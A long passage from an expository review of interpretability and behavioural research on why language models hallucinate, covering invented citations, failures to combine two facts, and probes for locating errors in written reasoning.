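The Anthropic researchers who studied the Michael Batkin example also found the most direct link between citations and the recall account. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it could not name one with confidence.

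For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and the known-answer features were not. When the researchers turned on the known-answer features, the model made up a paper. For Karpathy, some of the features that were active for Michael Jordan were also active, though more weakly. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

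Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains such errors as a misfire that can occur when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite fit this case, because the model had a good deal of information about Karpathy but couldn't name a paper of his. It had presumably learned that he works on deep learning, which would explain why it gave a famous deep-learning paper. Its recognition signal did not distinguish between having information about him and being able to name one of his papers.

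As with Batkin, the experiment helps explain why the model answered but not why it chose that answer. The result also comes from one prompt about a single author, and the researchers warn that they had to change features by much more than their natural activity to get clear effects. The user supplied Karpathy's name, so the experiment did not test names or titles that the model had written itself.

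### Real sources that do not support the claim

Researchers also use "citation hallucination" for a different error, in which the source exists but does not support the claim. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) puts this error in its own category, separate from references that mix real and invented details. A checker that only looks up titles and authors will miss it. Topaz and colleagues, for example, did not test whether the real papers that models named supported the passages. In this report, such a reference is not a citation fabrication, because nothing in the reference itself is false.

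Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, studied this error in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system finds documents and gives them to the model along with the question. In their example, a model correctly writes that the standard dose of a drug is 100 mg but cites a document that gives 10 mg. The correct source is also in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall it from memory and only needs to write its number in brackets.

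In one study, two Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported the sentence citing it. On a sample of 100 judgements, the larger model agreed fairly well with human assessors (0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The 3-billion-parameter model gave 93 unsupported citations out of 301, and the 8-billion-parameter model gave 107 out of 572.

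The researchers then computed four scores at the token for the document number. One measures how closely the model's state there matches the parts of the documents it attends to. Another measures how much attention goes to the first token of the input, which models seem to use as a kind of resting place. The other two use a, the update from attention at a given layer, and f, the update from the feed-forward neurons:

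force = ‖f‖

alignment = (a · f) / (‖a‖ ‖f‖)

Force is the size of the feed-forward update, which Dassen and colleagues interpret as the contribution of stored knowledge. Alignment is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposed.

A classifier using all four scores had an AUROC of 0.715 for the smaller model and 0.737 for the larger. On the larger model, this was a modest improvement over a simple measure of uncertainty about the next word, which reached 0.671. An earlier method based on internal states reached 0.536 on the larger model with the same kind of classifier. About two-thirds of the citations that the new classifier flagged in the larger model were actually correct.

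Force was higher for correct citations in both models. This goes against the earlier view that models misreport sources mainly because they rely too much on memory. Dassen and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge helps models confirm what the documents contain. Their evidence is only correlational, because they did not change the feed-forward updates to see whether the citations improved.

They also argue that the mechanism changes with size, because correct citations had higher alignment in the smaller model and lower alignment in the larger one. But this reversal appears with only one of three classifiers, and with the other two, correct citations had higher alignment in both models. Each classifier summarized the scores across layers differently, so the reversal may come from the choice of summary.

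### How much of the recall account carries over

The clearest agreement is on missing knowledge, since GPT-4.1 made more mistakes on less-cited papers, as the recall account would predict. But nobody has shown that the model fails to enrich obscure titles internally, as Yu, Cao and colleagues describe for obscure subjects. The confusion between Goodfellow's papers resembles the extraction errors they describe, but the evidence for this also comes only from the generated text.

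The Karpathy example provides causal evidence for a link between recognising a name and deciding to answer. The large studies of citations can't add much to this evidence because they made it hard for models to decline. Chen and colleagues required a fixed format with five fields, and Niimi asked for a list with no explanation, although his prompt allowed empty fields. In the biomedical study, where models could decline, Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of responses and invented a reference in 10.2%, the lowest rate of all 26 models. Among the responses where it gave a reference, it invented 21.3%, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Declining can reduce the number of false references, but researchers haven't studied whether a known-entity signal controls it when models are asked for citations.

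It is also unclear whether recognition works on titles the model has made up. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) provide some indirect evidence in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had GPT and Llama models suggest titles, then asked each model in separate sessions who had written them. The models often gave the right authors for real works, but their answers for invented works often disagreed across sessions. For example, one model attributed "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" to Mark Braverman and three others in one session, and to Ran Gelles and two others in another.

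Agrawal and colleagues infer that a model can have enough information to recognise its own invented titles, and that part of the problem may therefore lie in how it generates text. But they questioned the models after the titles were complete. The information may not be available while a model is choosing the next word of a title, or it may be available and have no effect. To find out, researchers could track the known-entity signal as the model writes each title, and change that signal before the model writes the authors' names.

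## Studies of questions that need two facts

In a composition failure, the model can recall two facts separately but doesn't combine them. For example, it may name Stevie Wonder as the singer of "Superstition" and Lula as Stevie Wonder's mother, but answer wrongly when asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". If it can write out its reasoning, it can write "Stevie Wonder" first, which leaves only one fact to recall. Most of the experiments below make it answer immediately, so it has to find the singer and then his mother in a single pass through the layers.

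### Two lookups in one pass

If the three-step account of recall applies twice, early layers should add information about Stevie Wonder at the last token of the song title. Attention should then carry that information to the end of the question, where later layers look up his mother. The order matters because information can't return to a layer it has already passed. If the model identifies the singer in layer 20 but stores the fact about his mother in layer 10, it can't use that fact.

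Yang and colleagues looked for signs of this process in three sizes of LLaMA 2, using 45,595 prompts. They replaced "Thriller" with "Superstition" and used the logit lens to check whether "Stevie" became more likely at the end of the title. It did in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They then strengthened the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether its answer moved closer to the one it gives when asked directly about his mother. It did in 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases. Chance would give 25%, but 40% is roughly what one would expect if the two effects were unrelated (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). Larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using him to find the mother. Results varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of types, the two-step process appeared in over 80% of cases.

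Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, compared right and wrong answers in six models. All the wrong answers came from questions where the model could give each fact separately. They read the internal states with Patchscopes, which copies a state into a new prompt and has the model generate a description of the entity it represents. At the end of the song title, they could read the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, usually from an early layer. The final answer typically appeared in later layers, at the last token of the question.

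The researchers could often find the bridge entity even when the model failed. In LLaMA 3 8B, they found it in 46% of cases, whether the model answered correctly or not. They could also read the correct final answer from the last token in 33% to 65% of failures. These figures may overstate how much information the model could use, because Patchscopes tries many layers and samples several outputs for each.

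### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues suspected that models often identify the bridge entity too late. To test this, they copied the state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and reran the rest of the model. They called this back-patching. In the "Superstition" example, a state that already represents Stevie Wonder passes again through layers that may contain facts about him.

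| Model | Number of layers | Layer where the bridge first appears, right answers | The same, wrong answers | Failures repaired by patching at the end of the title | Failures repaired by patching at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
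| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of failures, but a failure counts as repaired if any pair of layers produces the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some answers may become correct by chance. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't practical, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones. Still, the patched state comes from the model's own processing of the question, so the repairs suggest that in many failures the model already has what it needs to answer correctly.

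The evidence on timing is weaker. The bridge entity appeared later for wrong answers in only four of the six models, and in LLaMA 2 7B the difference was 0.2 layers. Late identification may explain some failures, but these averages give little reason to think it explains most.

### Longer chains of facts

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions that need two, three or four facts. Based on their counts, Llama 3 got 41% of two-fact questions wrong even when it had learned both facts, and GPT-J got 56% wrong. With three facts, the error rates rose to 59% for Llama 3 and 73% for GPT-J.

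Composition failures made up 58% of Llama 3's wrong answers in this dataset, but 34% of GPT-J's. The other errors involved at least one fact that the model didn't know. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but composition failures could well make up a larger share of errors as models learn more facts.

The order of steps also does not hold in longer chains. On two-step questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer appeared before the first bridge entity. On average, the answer appeared at the last token of the question in layer 4.2, and the bridge entity appeared at its own position in layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that models partly guess the final answer from the question as a whole, without working through every step. On questions the models failed, there was less early recall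 of the later entities, and attention extracted the answer more weakly. Both processes are part of the recall account, but they work less well in long questions than in short ones.

### Failures in some contexts and in all of them

A model might fail to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition" but name her correctly when asked about another Stevie Wonder song. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) separated such cases from those where the model didn't use the second fact correctly in any two-step question in the dataset. The table shows how often the researchers could read each entity in Llama 3 8B.

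| Group | Bridge at the end of the title | Bridge at the end of the question | Right answer at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 63.1% | 67.8% | 56.5% |
| Wrong, but the second fact works in other questions | 75.2% | 59.8% | 22.7% |
| Wrong, and the second fact works in no question | 48.7% | 17.7% | 18.3% |

When the model used the second fact successfully in other questions, the bridge entity usually reached the end of the question but often didn't lead to the right answer. Yao and colleagues think the signal for the bridge was too weak. When the model never used the second fact successfully, the bridge rarely reached the end, which they attribute to a failure to pass it on. Their interventions support this distinction. Back-patching worked better when the second fact had worked in other questions, and copying the state from the end of the title to the end of the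 question usually worked better when it never had.

The groups are less distinct than they look. If only one question in the dataset asks about Stevie Wonder's mother, a model that gets it wrong automatically counts as never using that fact. In the group where the second fact never worked, the bridge entity also appeared less often at the end of the title, so some of these failures may begin before the model has identified the bridge entity.

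### Shortcuts and invented facts

A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. Its training data may contain a sentence that connects Lula directly with "Superstition", or the model may just name a famous person's mother. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could still answer without the song title or without the word "singer". This catches some shortcuts, but not memorised answers to the whole question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, cite *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) as evidence that memorised answers explain much, though not all, of models' success on two-step questions. If so, some of the differences between right and wrong answers may reflect memorisation rather than composition.

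Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by training four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. The training data also contained 450 similar chains with the two-step questions answered, as examples of the task. On 243 new chains, the models had learned the individual facts but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, a failure known as the two-hop curse.

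The researchers also tested the timing explanation. If order were the only problem, facts stored at random should be in the right order about half the time, giving roughly 50% accuracy. The researchers trained the first fact of each chain into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 and the second into layers 12 to 24, so that the facts were in the right order. The model still failed, so correct timing isn't enough to combine newly learnt facts.

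Models did better when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created the person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew the real-world facts about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in a little under a third of the cases where it could have. The model can't have memorised these answers, because no earlier text connects the fictional person with Scala's creator.

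Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" creates an internal state that is suited to producing the word "Hay" but may not be suited to looking up facts about Hay. If so, the model has the bridge entity in the wrong form, no matter how early it appears.

### Small models trained from scratch

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, studied a similar mismatch in small models trained only on artificial facts. In the running example, the training data would include "Superstition, singer: Stevie Wonder" and "Stevie Wonder, mother: Lula", but never the combined question. The models learned the separate facts but failed on the combined question. When they copied the state for the singer from the first fact into the second, the models couldn't produce "Lula".

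Lin and colleagues fixed this by adding examples to the data in which each bridge entity maps to itself, as in "Stevie Wonder: Stevie Wonder". They called this an identity bridge. The models could then answer combined questions they had never seen. When the researchers kept these examples for only some entities, accuracy closely followed the share of entities that had them.

The repaired models may still not work in two steps. Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that gives each possible answer a score by adding up the contributions of the input tokens:

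score(Lula) = W(Superstition, Lula) + W(singer, Lula) + W(mother, Lula)

Here W is a table of learnt scores. The words "singer" and "mother" mainly determine the type of answer, so the song's row has to score Lula above other mothers. With an identity bridge, Stevie Wonder's row has high scores for both himself and Lula. The song's row already has a high score for Stevie Wonder, and training favours solutions in which similar rows share a pattern, so the song's row also gains a high score for Lula. The model has learnt a direct link from the song to the mother, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. Accuracy was almost perfect when the data had one kind of first fact, but fell steadily as the number of kinds rose to nine.

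These results don't carry over directly to pretrained models, which can already repeat a name they have read and so have something like an identity bridge. In back-patching experiments on pretrained models, a later state sometimes works in place of an earlier one, whereas the copied state failed completely in the small models without the extra examples. The small-model results show that a mismatch between output and input can prevent composition, but not how often it does so in a large model.

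Two other studies of models trained on controlled data found related problems. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), lower layers identified the bridge entity correctly, but upper layers had mostly learned to turn the second fact into an output rather than reason with it. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small transformers on fragments of longer chains, such as "B is A plus 1". The models calculated individual values correctly but couldn't put the steps in the right order until the prompt included worked examples.

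### Choosing between two scientists

Recent commercial models can also answer incorrectly when they know the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions that each describe one of two similar scientists. Most of the description fits both, but one detail rules out one of them. In a simplified example, the model must decide whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The researchers also asked a direct question about each scientist to check whether the model knew the facts behind that detail.

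The table shows how the models did on the direct questions when they had chosen the wrong scientist. The figures for one wrong direct answer come from subtracting the other two figures from the total.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices, share of all questions | Both direct answers right, share of wrong choices | One wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 60.66% | 38.05% | 1.29% |
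| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 36.26% | 58.79% | 4.95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 55.10% | 42.97% | 1.93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 45.31% | 49.19% | 5.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.50% | 78.08% | 21.92% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.15% | 80.43% | 19.57% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 57.56% | 38.95% | 3.49% |
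| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 53.00% | 44.33% | 2.67% |

Ignorance of both facts accounts for at most 5.50% of the errors. But this figure understates the role of missing knowledge, since lacking just one fact may be enough to cause an error. With low thinking, Claude chose wrongly on 39.7% of the questions where it lacked at least one fact and on 19.0% of those where it knew both, so missing knowledge leaves many errors unexplained.

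When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.38%. The models could compare the scientists when the prompt supplied the facts, so the difficulty seems to lie in retrieving the facts for the comparison.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcuts learned from frequent associations in the training data. They show mathematically that a common association can outweigh the correct one, but they assume that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two, which is close to assuming that the decisive detail has no effect. They did not measure how often the associations occur in training data, and they describe their evidence as behavioural, not mechanistic. A simple preference for famous names doesn't fit the results, because errors were less common when the wrong scientist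 was the more famous one.

Scientist QA differs from the "Superstition" question in two ways. The prompt names both scientists, so the model doesn't have to find a bridge entity, and its wrong answer is one of those two names rather than something the model made up. The layer-timing explanation therefore doesn't apply directly.

Models can still hallucinate when the prompt supplies the facts they need. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer from graphs and tables written into the prompt. They link the errors to attention that concentrates on shortcut-like cues and to feed-forward layers that fail to use the supplied facts, so that the model relies on memory instead. The feed-forward failure was consistent across tasks, while the attention pattern varied. They found similar patterns in multi-step questions.

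### Whether recall can still explain these errors

In a composition failure, the model has both facts and often identifies the bridge entity internally. In Scientist QA, it can often answer both direct questions and still make the wrong choice. Missing knowledge and failed recognition alone therefore do not account for these errors.

Each step may still rely on the same recall circuits, and the problem may lie in the connection between them. Patching, which replaces one internal representation with another, provides good evidence for part of this. Yao and colleagues took a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and replaced the representation of France with that of China. If later layers look up facts about whatever entity they receive, the answer should change to the renminbi. Such replacements worked in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B.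 Replacing the relation, for instance "currency" with "capital", worked in only about 55% of cases in both models, so the evidence is weaker for the relation than for the entity.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, comes closer to testing the failures. Shi trained three pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person now being a citizen of Japan. The models almost always stated the new fact correctly, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that depended on it, such as who the head of state of the person's country is. In 25% to 56% of their errors on these questions, they gave the bridge entity itself, here "Japan".

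Shi then inserted the model's internal state from reading "Japan" at the point in the question where the model needed the country. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. The gains in the other two models were smaller. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one never gave more than 20% accuracy, so the improvement depended on inserting the right country. The insertion also worked only if made by the middle layers, which fits the idea that information can arrive too late.

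The form of the information matters too. Ordinary training left the state at that point about as far from "Japan" as before. When Shi instead trained that state to match the one produced by reading "Japan", accuracy on the dependent questions rose to between 62% and 71%, compared with only 51% to 54% on similar questions that the models answered from their original knowledge. This supports Balesni and colleagues' explanation of the two-hop curse.

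Models seem to look up the second fact less reliably inside a two-step question than when asked for it directly, so Shi's conclusion that their reasoning is intact goes a little too far. Even in models without any changed facts, inserting the right entity gave correct answers to only 57% to 68% of the questions, although the models gave 86% to 91% of the second facts correctly when asked directly. The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap.

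The recall account can therefore explain much of what happens within each step, but not how the result of one lookup becomes the input to the next. Experiments on single facts can't show this, because the question already contains the name the model has to look up. There is no comparable patching evidence for Scientist QA, so it is unclear whether those errors arise in recall, in the comparison or between the two.

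## Studies of errors in longer reasoning

When a model writes out its steps before answering, it can refer back to each result. But a wrong result also stays in the text, and later steps may build on it unless the model corrects it. Researchers therefore want to know where an error starts and whether it makes the final answer wrong.

Suppose the shop in the earlier pen example sells its good pens for 50p each. A model might work out the takings as follows:

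1. There are 17 boxes of 24 pens, and 9 pens are broken.
2. 17 × 24 = 398. ← *first error: the product is 408*
3. 398 − 9 = 389, so there are 389 good pens.
4. 389 × £0.50 = £194.50.

Steps 3 and 4 carry the error into the total, which should be £199.50.

Yu, Li and colleagues propose recording five things about such a solution. The first is whether an error starts in an unsupported premise, as it would if step 1 gave 20 pens per box. The second is whether it starts in an invalid inference, such as the false product in step 2. The third is whether later steps reuse the error. The fourth is whether the answer agrees with the written steps, which it would not if the model wrote "389 good pens" and then gave £199.50. The fifth is whether the system broke a rule fixed in advance, such as a rule to verify an answer before releasing it.

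A reader can check only as much of this as the provider shows. If a summary includes only the claim that 389 good pens bring in £194.50, the reader can tell that the total is wrong, but not whether the model misread the question or multiplied badly. Yu and colleagues mark such cases as unknown. Even the full text may not explain the answer. Hu, Gu and colleagues cite experiments on artificial tasks in which models gave correct answers after invalid reasoning.

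### Scoring how deeply a model processes each step

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for signs of error in how a model's predictions change in its late layers. They used the logit lens to read word probabilities at several late layers and compared them with the final ones:

reasoning score of a step = average of JSD(final probabilities, probabilities at layer j)

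The average covers every token in the step and every chosen layer j. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. A low score means that the model's word probabilities were already nearly final before the late layers.

Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as shallow pattern-matching. To test this, they added irrelevant remarks to maths problems. In the pen question, such a remark might be that four of the pens were blue. In correct solutions by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, steps where these remarks had misled the model scored lower than the others. This supports the interpretation, but the score measures only how late the model settles on a word. Correctly copying "24" from the question should also give a low score.

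The researchers then compared correct and hallucinated solutions to maths, science and multi-step factual questions. In the hallucinated ones, scores varied more during the early steps, and later steps paid more attention to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores. They also found steps with very high scores, which they call overthinking, where the model often replaced a correct result with a wrong one. However, they took these examples only from hallucinated solutions, which must contain an error somewhere. It would be useful to compare them with sharp rises in score in correct solutions.

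Their detector combines the average score, its early variation, the attention to unusual steps, and the link between the score and the model's uncertainty about its own words. The table compares the detector's AUROC with those of two baselines: EigenScore, an earlier method based on internal states, and solution length alone.

| Model and questions | Sun and colleagues' detector | EigenScore | Length alone |
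|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 0.798 | 0.754 | 0.535 |
| 7B, science | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.551 |
| 7B, multi-step factual | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.582 |
| 14B, maths | 0.729 | 0.671 | 0.518 |
| 14B, science | 0.765 | 0.615 | 0.581 |
| 14B, multi-step factual | 0.726 | 0.672 | 0.597 |

The detector is moderately accurate and usually better than the alternatives, but on the smaller model's science answers, GPT-4o did better from the text alone (0.705). The detector also scores the whole solution, so it can't locate the error in the pen calculation at step 2.

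Sun and colleagues also trained two small models with a reward for higher reasoning scores, up to a cutoff. This led to higher accuracy than ordinary training on the same 2,000 examples in eight of ten comparisons, usually by a few percentage points or less. One of the gains, from 33.3% to 36.7% on a competition with 30 problems, is a single extra correct answer. All ten comparisons measure final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning steps became more truthful.

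### Locating the step that loses the answer

The first error in a solution may not be the one that costs the model the answer. After writing 398, a model might check the product, find 408 and finish correctly. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, therefore looked for the step after which the model can no longer recover. They restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution and counted how often it reached the right answer:

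V(t) = chance of a right answer when the model continues from step t

V*(t) = highest V at step t or at any later step of the same solution

failing step = first t at which V*(t) ≤ 0.1

If V* is already that low before the first step, the problem is probably too hard for the model. If V* never gets that low, another attempt could succeed from any of the points checked. Otherwise, the solution fails at one particular step. In Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters working on hard maths problems, most wrong solutions had a V* that low from the start, and solutions that failed at one step were the next most common.

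Subhnil and colleagues first trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance to conclude that a probe used information from the internal states only if it beat the text classifier by at least 0.05, and this probe did not.

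The probe also did worst on the solutions where a warning would be most useful. In the larger model, it rated 81% of the solutions with a failing step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of those that another attempt could have fixed. A second probe, trained differently on the same internal states, gave the opposite order, so the order depends at least partly on how the researchers trained the probe.

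Finding the failing step was harder still. These steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through a solution, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. They counted a guess as correct if it fell within two steps of the failing step. On 2,289 solutions by the smaller model, a probe trained specifically for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging several probes beat the rule, but with only one of the two training settings. For the larger model, they tested a single type of probe, and the rule beat it in all five runs.

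This doesn't show that the information is missing from the internal states. The researchers labelled failing steps from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, so some labels must be wrong, which they suspect is the main problem. In about half of the solutions, they also read the state for the final step from a token in an earlier step. Each step is at least 400 tokens long, so even a correct guess identifies a long passage rather than a single false product.

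The target is also unusual because whether a step is failing depends on what this particular model would write next. A stronger model might recover from the same text. Subhnil and colleagues cite more positive results for the first invalid step. Alvarez and Baheri used the geometry of internal states to find it, and Zhao and colleagues used attribution graphs to judge whether individual steps were valid. These results are compatible with the failure to find the point of no return, since a model can write an invalid step and still recover.

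### Detecting an error without predicting the result

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors so that they knew where each one was. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. They trained linear probes to tell the altered text from the original in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested one of these models both with and without extended reasoning.

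The AUROC was above 0.98 in every case. It stayed above 0.91 when the type of error being tested was left out of the probe's training data, so the probe was not just detecting one specific error, such as numbers that were ten times too large. But the same probes could not predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

The second result is less certain than the first. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 86 problems, and the models solved at most 31% of them when no error was planted. The planted error could therefore have spoiled an otherwise correct answer on at most about 27 problems. A weak signal could easily go unnoticed in so few cases.

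The models' stated confidence was also not a useful warning of errors. When the researchers asked for confidence scores, the scores clustered at the two extremes, and the error rates of the high- and low-confidence groups were indistinguishable. In another test, the researchers had the models regenerate the earlier answer whenever the probe flagged an error. The probe then flagged 32% to 39% of cases instead of nearly all of them, but accuracy did not improve, possibly because the models could not solve most of the problems.

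Because the researchers supplied the wrong numbers, these probes may detect a contradiction in the model's input, and the model's internal state could be different when it makes its own mistake. The probes also don't identify which step is wrong, a problem Goel and colleagues leave for later work.

Subhnil and colleagues describe a more direct test of whether such signals influence the answer. Yuan and colleagues trained probes to predict correctness, then pushed the internal states of two models along the direction the probes had found. This did not consistently raise accuracy, and they concluded that the signal is diagnostic.

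### Known facts misstated during reasoning

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest link between recall and reasoning. It studies facts that a model gets wrong in a solution but right when asked about them separately. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 2,500 problems from a maths dataset. A much larger model marked the answers, located the error in each wrong solution, and rewrote any false fact as a separate question. In the pen example, the question would be "What is 17 × 24?" If the small model answered correctly, the researchers concluded that it knew the fact and that the earlier reasoning had interfered.

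| Result, share of all problems | First judge | Second judge, same solutions | After further training, first judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 66.32% | 64.40% | 72.24% |
| Known fact misstated | 22.76% | 21.00% | 16.90% |
| Conflict with the context | 7.12% | 10.20% | 7.68% |
| Missing knowledge | 3.80% | 4.40% | 3.18% |

The first judge classified about 68% of the wrong answers as misstatements of known facts and about 11% as missing knowledge. The second judge classified 59% as misstatements of known facts, which is still by far the largest group.

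The method may overstate the effect of context, because asking the question separately also gives the model a second attempt. Suppose the model gets a certain multiplication wrong one time in ten, whatever comes before it. If researchers pick out the failures and ask again, it will answer correctly nine times in ten, even though the context had no effect. Researchers could rule this out by having the model redo the step in its original context and comparing the two success rates, but the procedure of Hu, Hu and colleagues doesn't include this.

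Their other experiment, which added irrelevant conditions to maths questions without changing the answers, gives better evidence of interference. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% on a set of fairly easy word problems, and by 7 to 8 points on two harder sets. A version trained for longer reasoning lost 6 to 13 points. But the distraction came from the question, so the result doesn't show how much a model's own earlier steps interfere.

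The researchers also tried to reduce these errors by rewarding steps that agreed with the model's other attempts at the same problem. The share of problems with misstated known facts fell from 22.76% before any training to 16.90% afterwards. Ordinary training for correct answers also improved the model's maths scores, so these figures don't show how much of the fall came from the new reward.

The "facts" in this study are probably mostly formulas, theorems and calculations, since the problems are mathematical. Recalling that the area of a circle is πr² may resemble recalling a country's capital, but multiplying 17 by 24 usually takes some computation. The study doesn't separate recalled facts from computed ones.

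*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) treats recall as a distinct part of reasoning. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues divided written solutions into passages and had GPT-5 label each as one of eight operations, including recall, deduction and arithmetic. GPT-5's labels matched the majority view of human annotators in 76% of a small sample. They then trained classifiers on Qwen3-8B's correct solutions to identify the operation from the model's internal state.

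In solutions with wrong answers, the classifiers worked almost as well on passages that contained an error (AUROC 0.955) as on those that did not (0.971). The difference was clearest for deduction and arithmetic, and small for recall. The model's internal states therefore look about as much like recall when it gets a formula wrong as when it gets it right. This resembles the finding for named entities that false answers with a strong learnt association have similar internal states to correct ones. But these classifiers identify the kind of operation, so one trained to detect false recall might still find a difference.

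Jeong and colleagues also blocked attention to the 30 tokens before a passage, which weakened the signal at the passage's first token for the operation it performs. Earlier text therefore affects how the model starts to recall a formula. This makes interference from earlier text plausible, though they did not test whether such interference causes errors.

### False claims that survive checking

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, studied long reasoning about internet technical standards, where they could check each claim against the published documents. They analysed only the text the models wrote, so their results describe the models' behaviour but not its internal cause.

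Of the 863 questions that contained false statements, 484 (56%) consistently led to hallucinated answers, and the model consistently rejected the error in only 92 (11%). Within the hallucinated answers, the model rejected or corrected about three-quarters of the false statements, but in some of these cases it still made up further claims to fit the question.

The researchers also edited the reasoning to correct hallucinations, but this reversed the outcome in only 22.5% of cases. They argue that reflection reinforces errors, partly because hallucinated solutions contain many more words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". For questions based on true information, wrong solutions averaged 37.1 of these words and correct ones 16.9. Wrong solutions were also longer, with 53 claims compared with 37, so the increase per claim is about 50%. A model may also use more of these words when a question is hard.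 The failed edits are better evidence that errors persist, because the researchers changed the text themselves.

### Whether better reasoning costs factual accuracy

If training for reasoning made models worse at facts, researchers would have a strong reason to study reasoning errors and factual errors together. Hu, Gu and colleagues see growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but the studies they review disagree. One found that a full training process, with both worked examples and rewards for correct answers, reduced hallucination. Another found that the reward stage often increased it, even after training on examples. Hu, Gu and colleagues also cite evidence that such rewards make models less willing to decline to answer, even when a question has no answer.

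Many of these comparisons involve models that differ in several ways at once. Yu and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, in which one specified change must improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability:

ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF

ΔR and ΔF are the changes in reasoning ability and factual reliability, and δR and δF are the smallest changes worth counting, chosen in advance. Both versions of the model must answer the same questions and be graded the same way. In a study of training, both versions must also start from the same base model, and everything else about their training must be the same.

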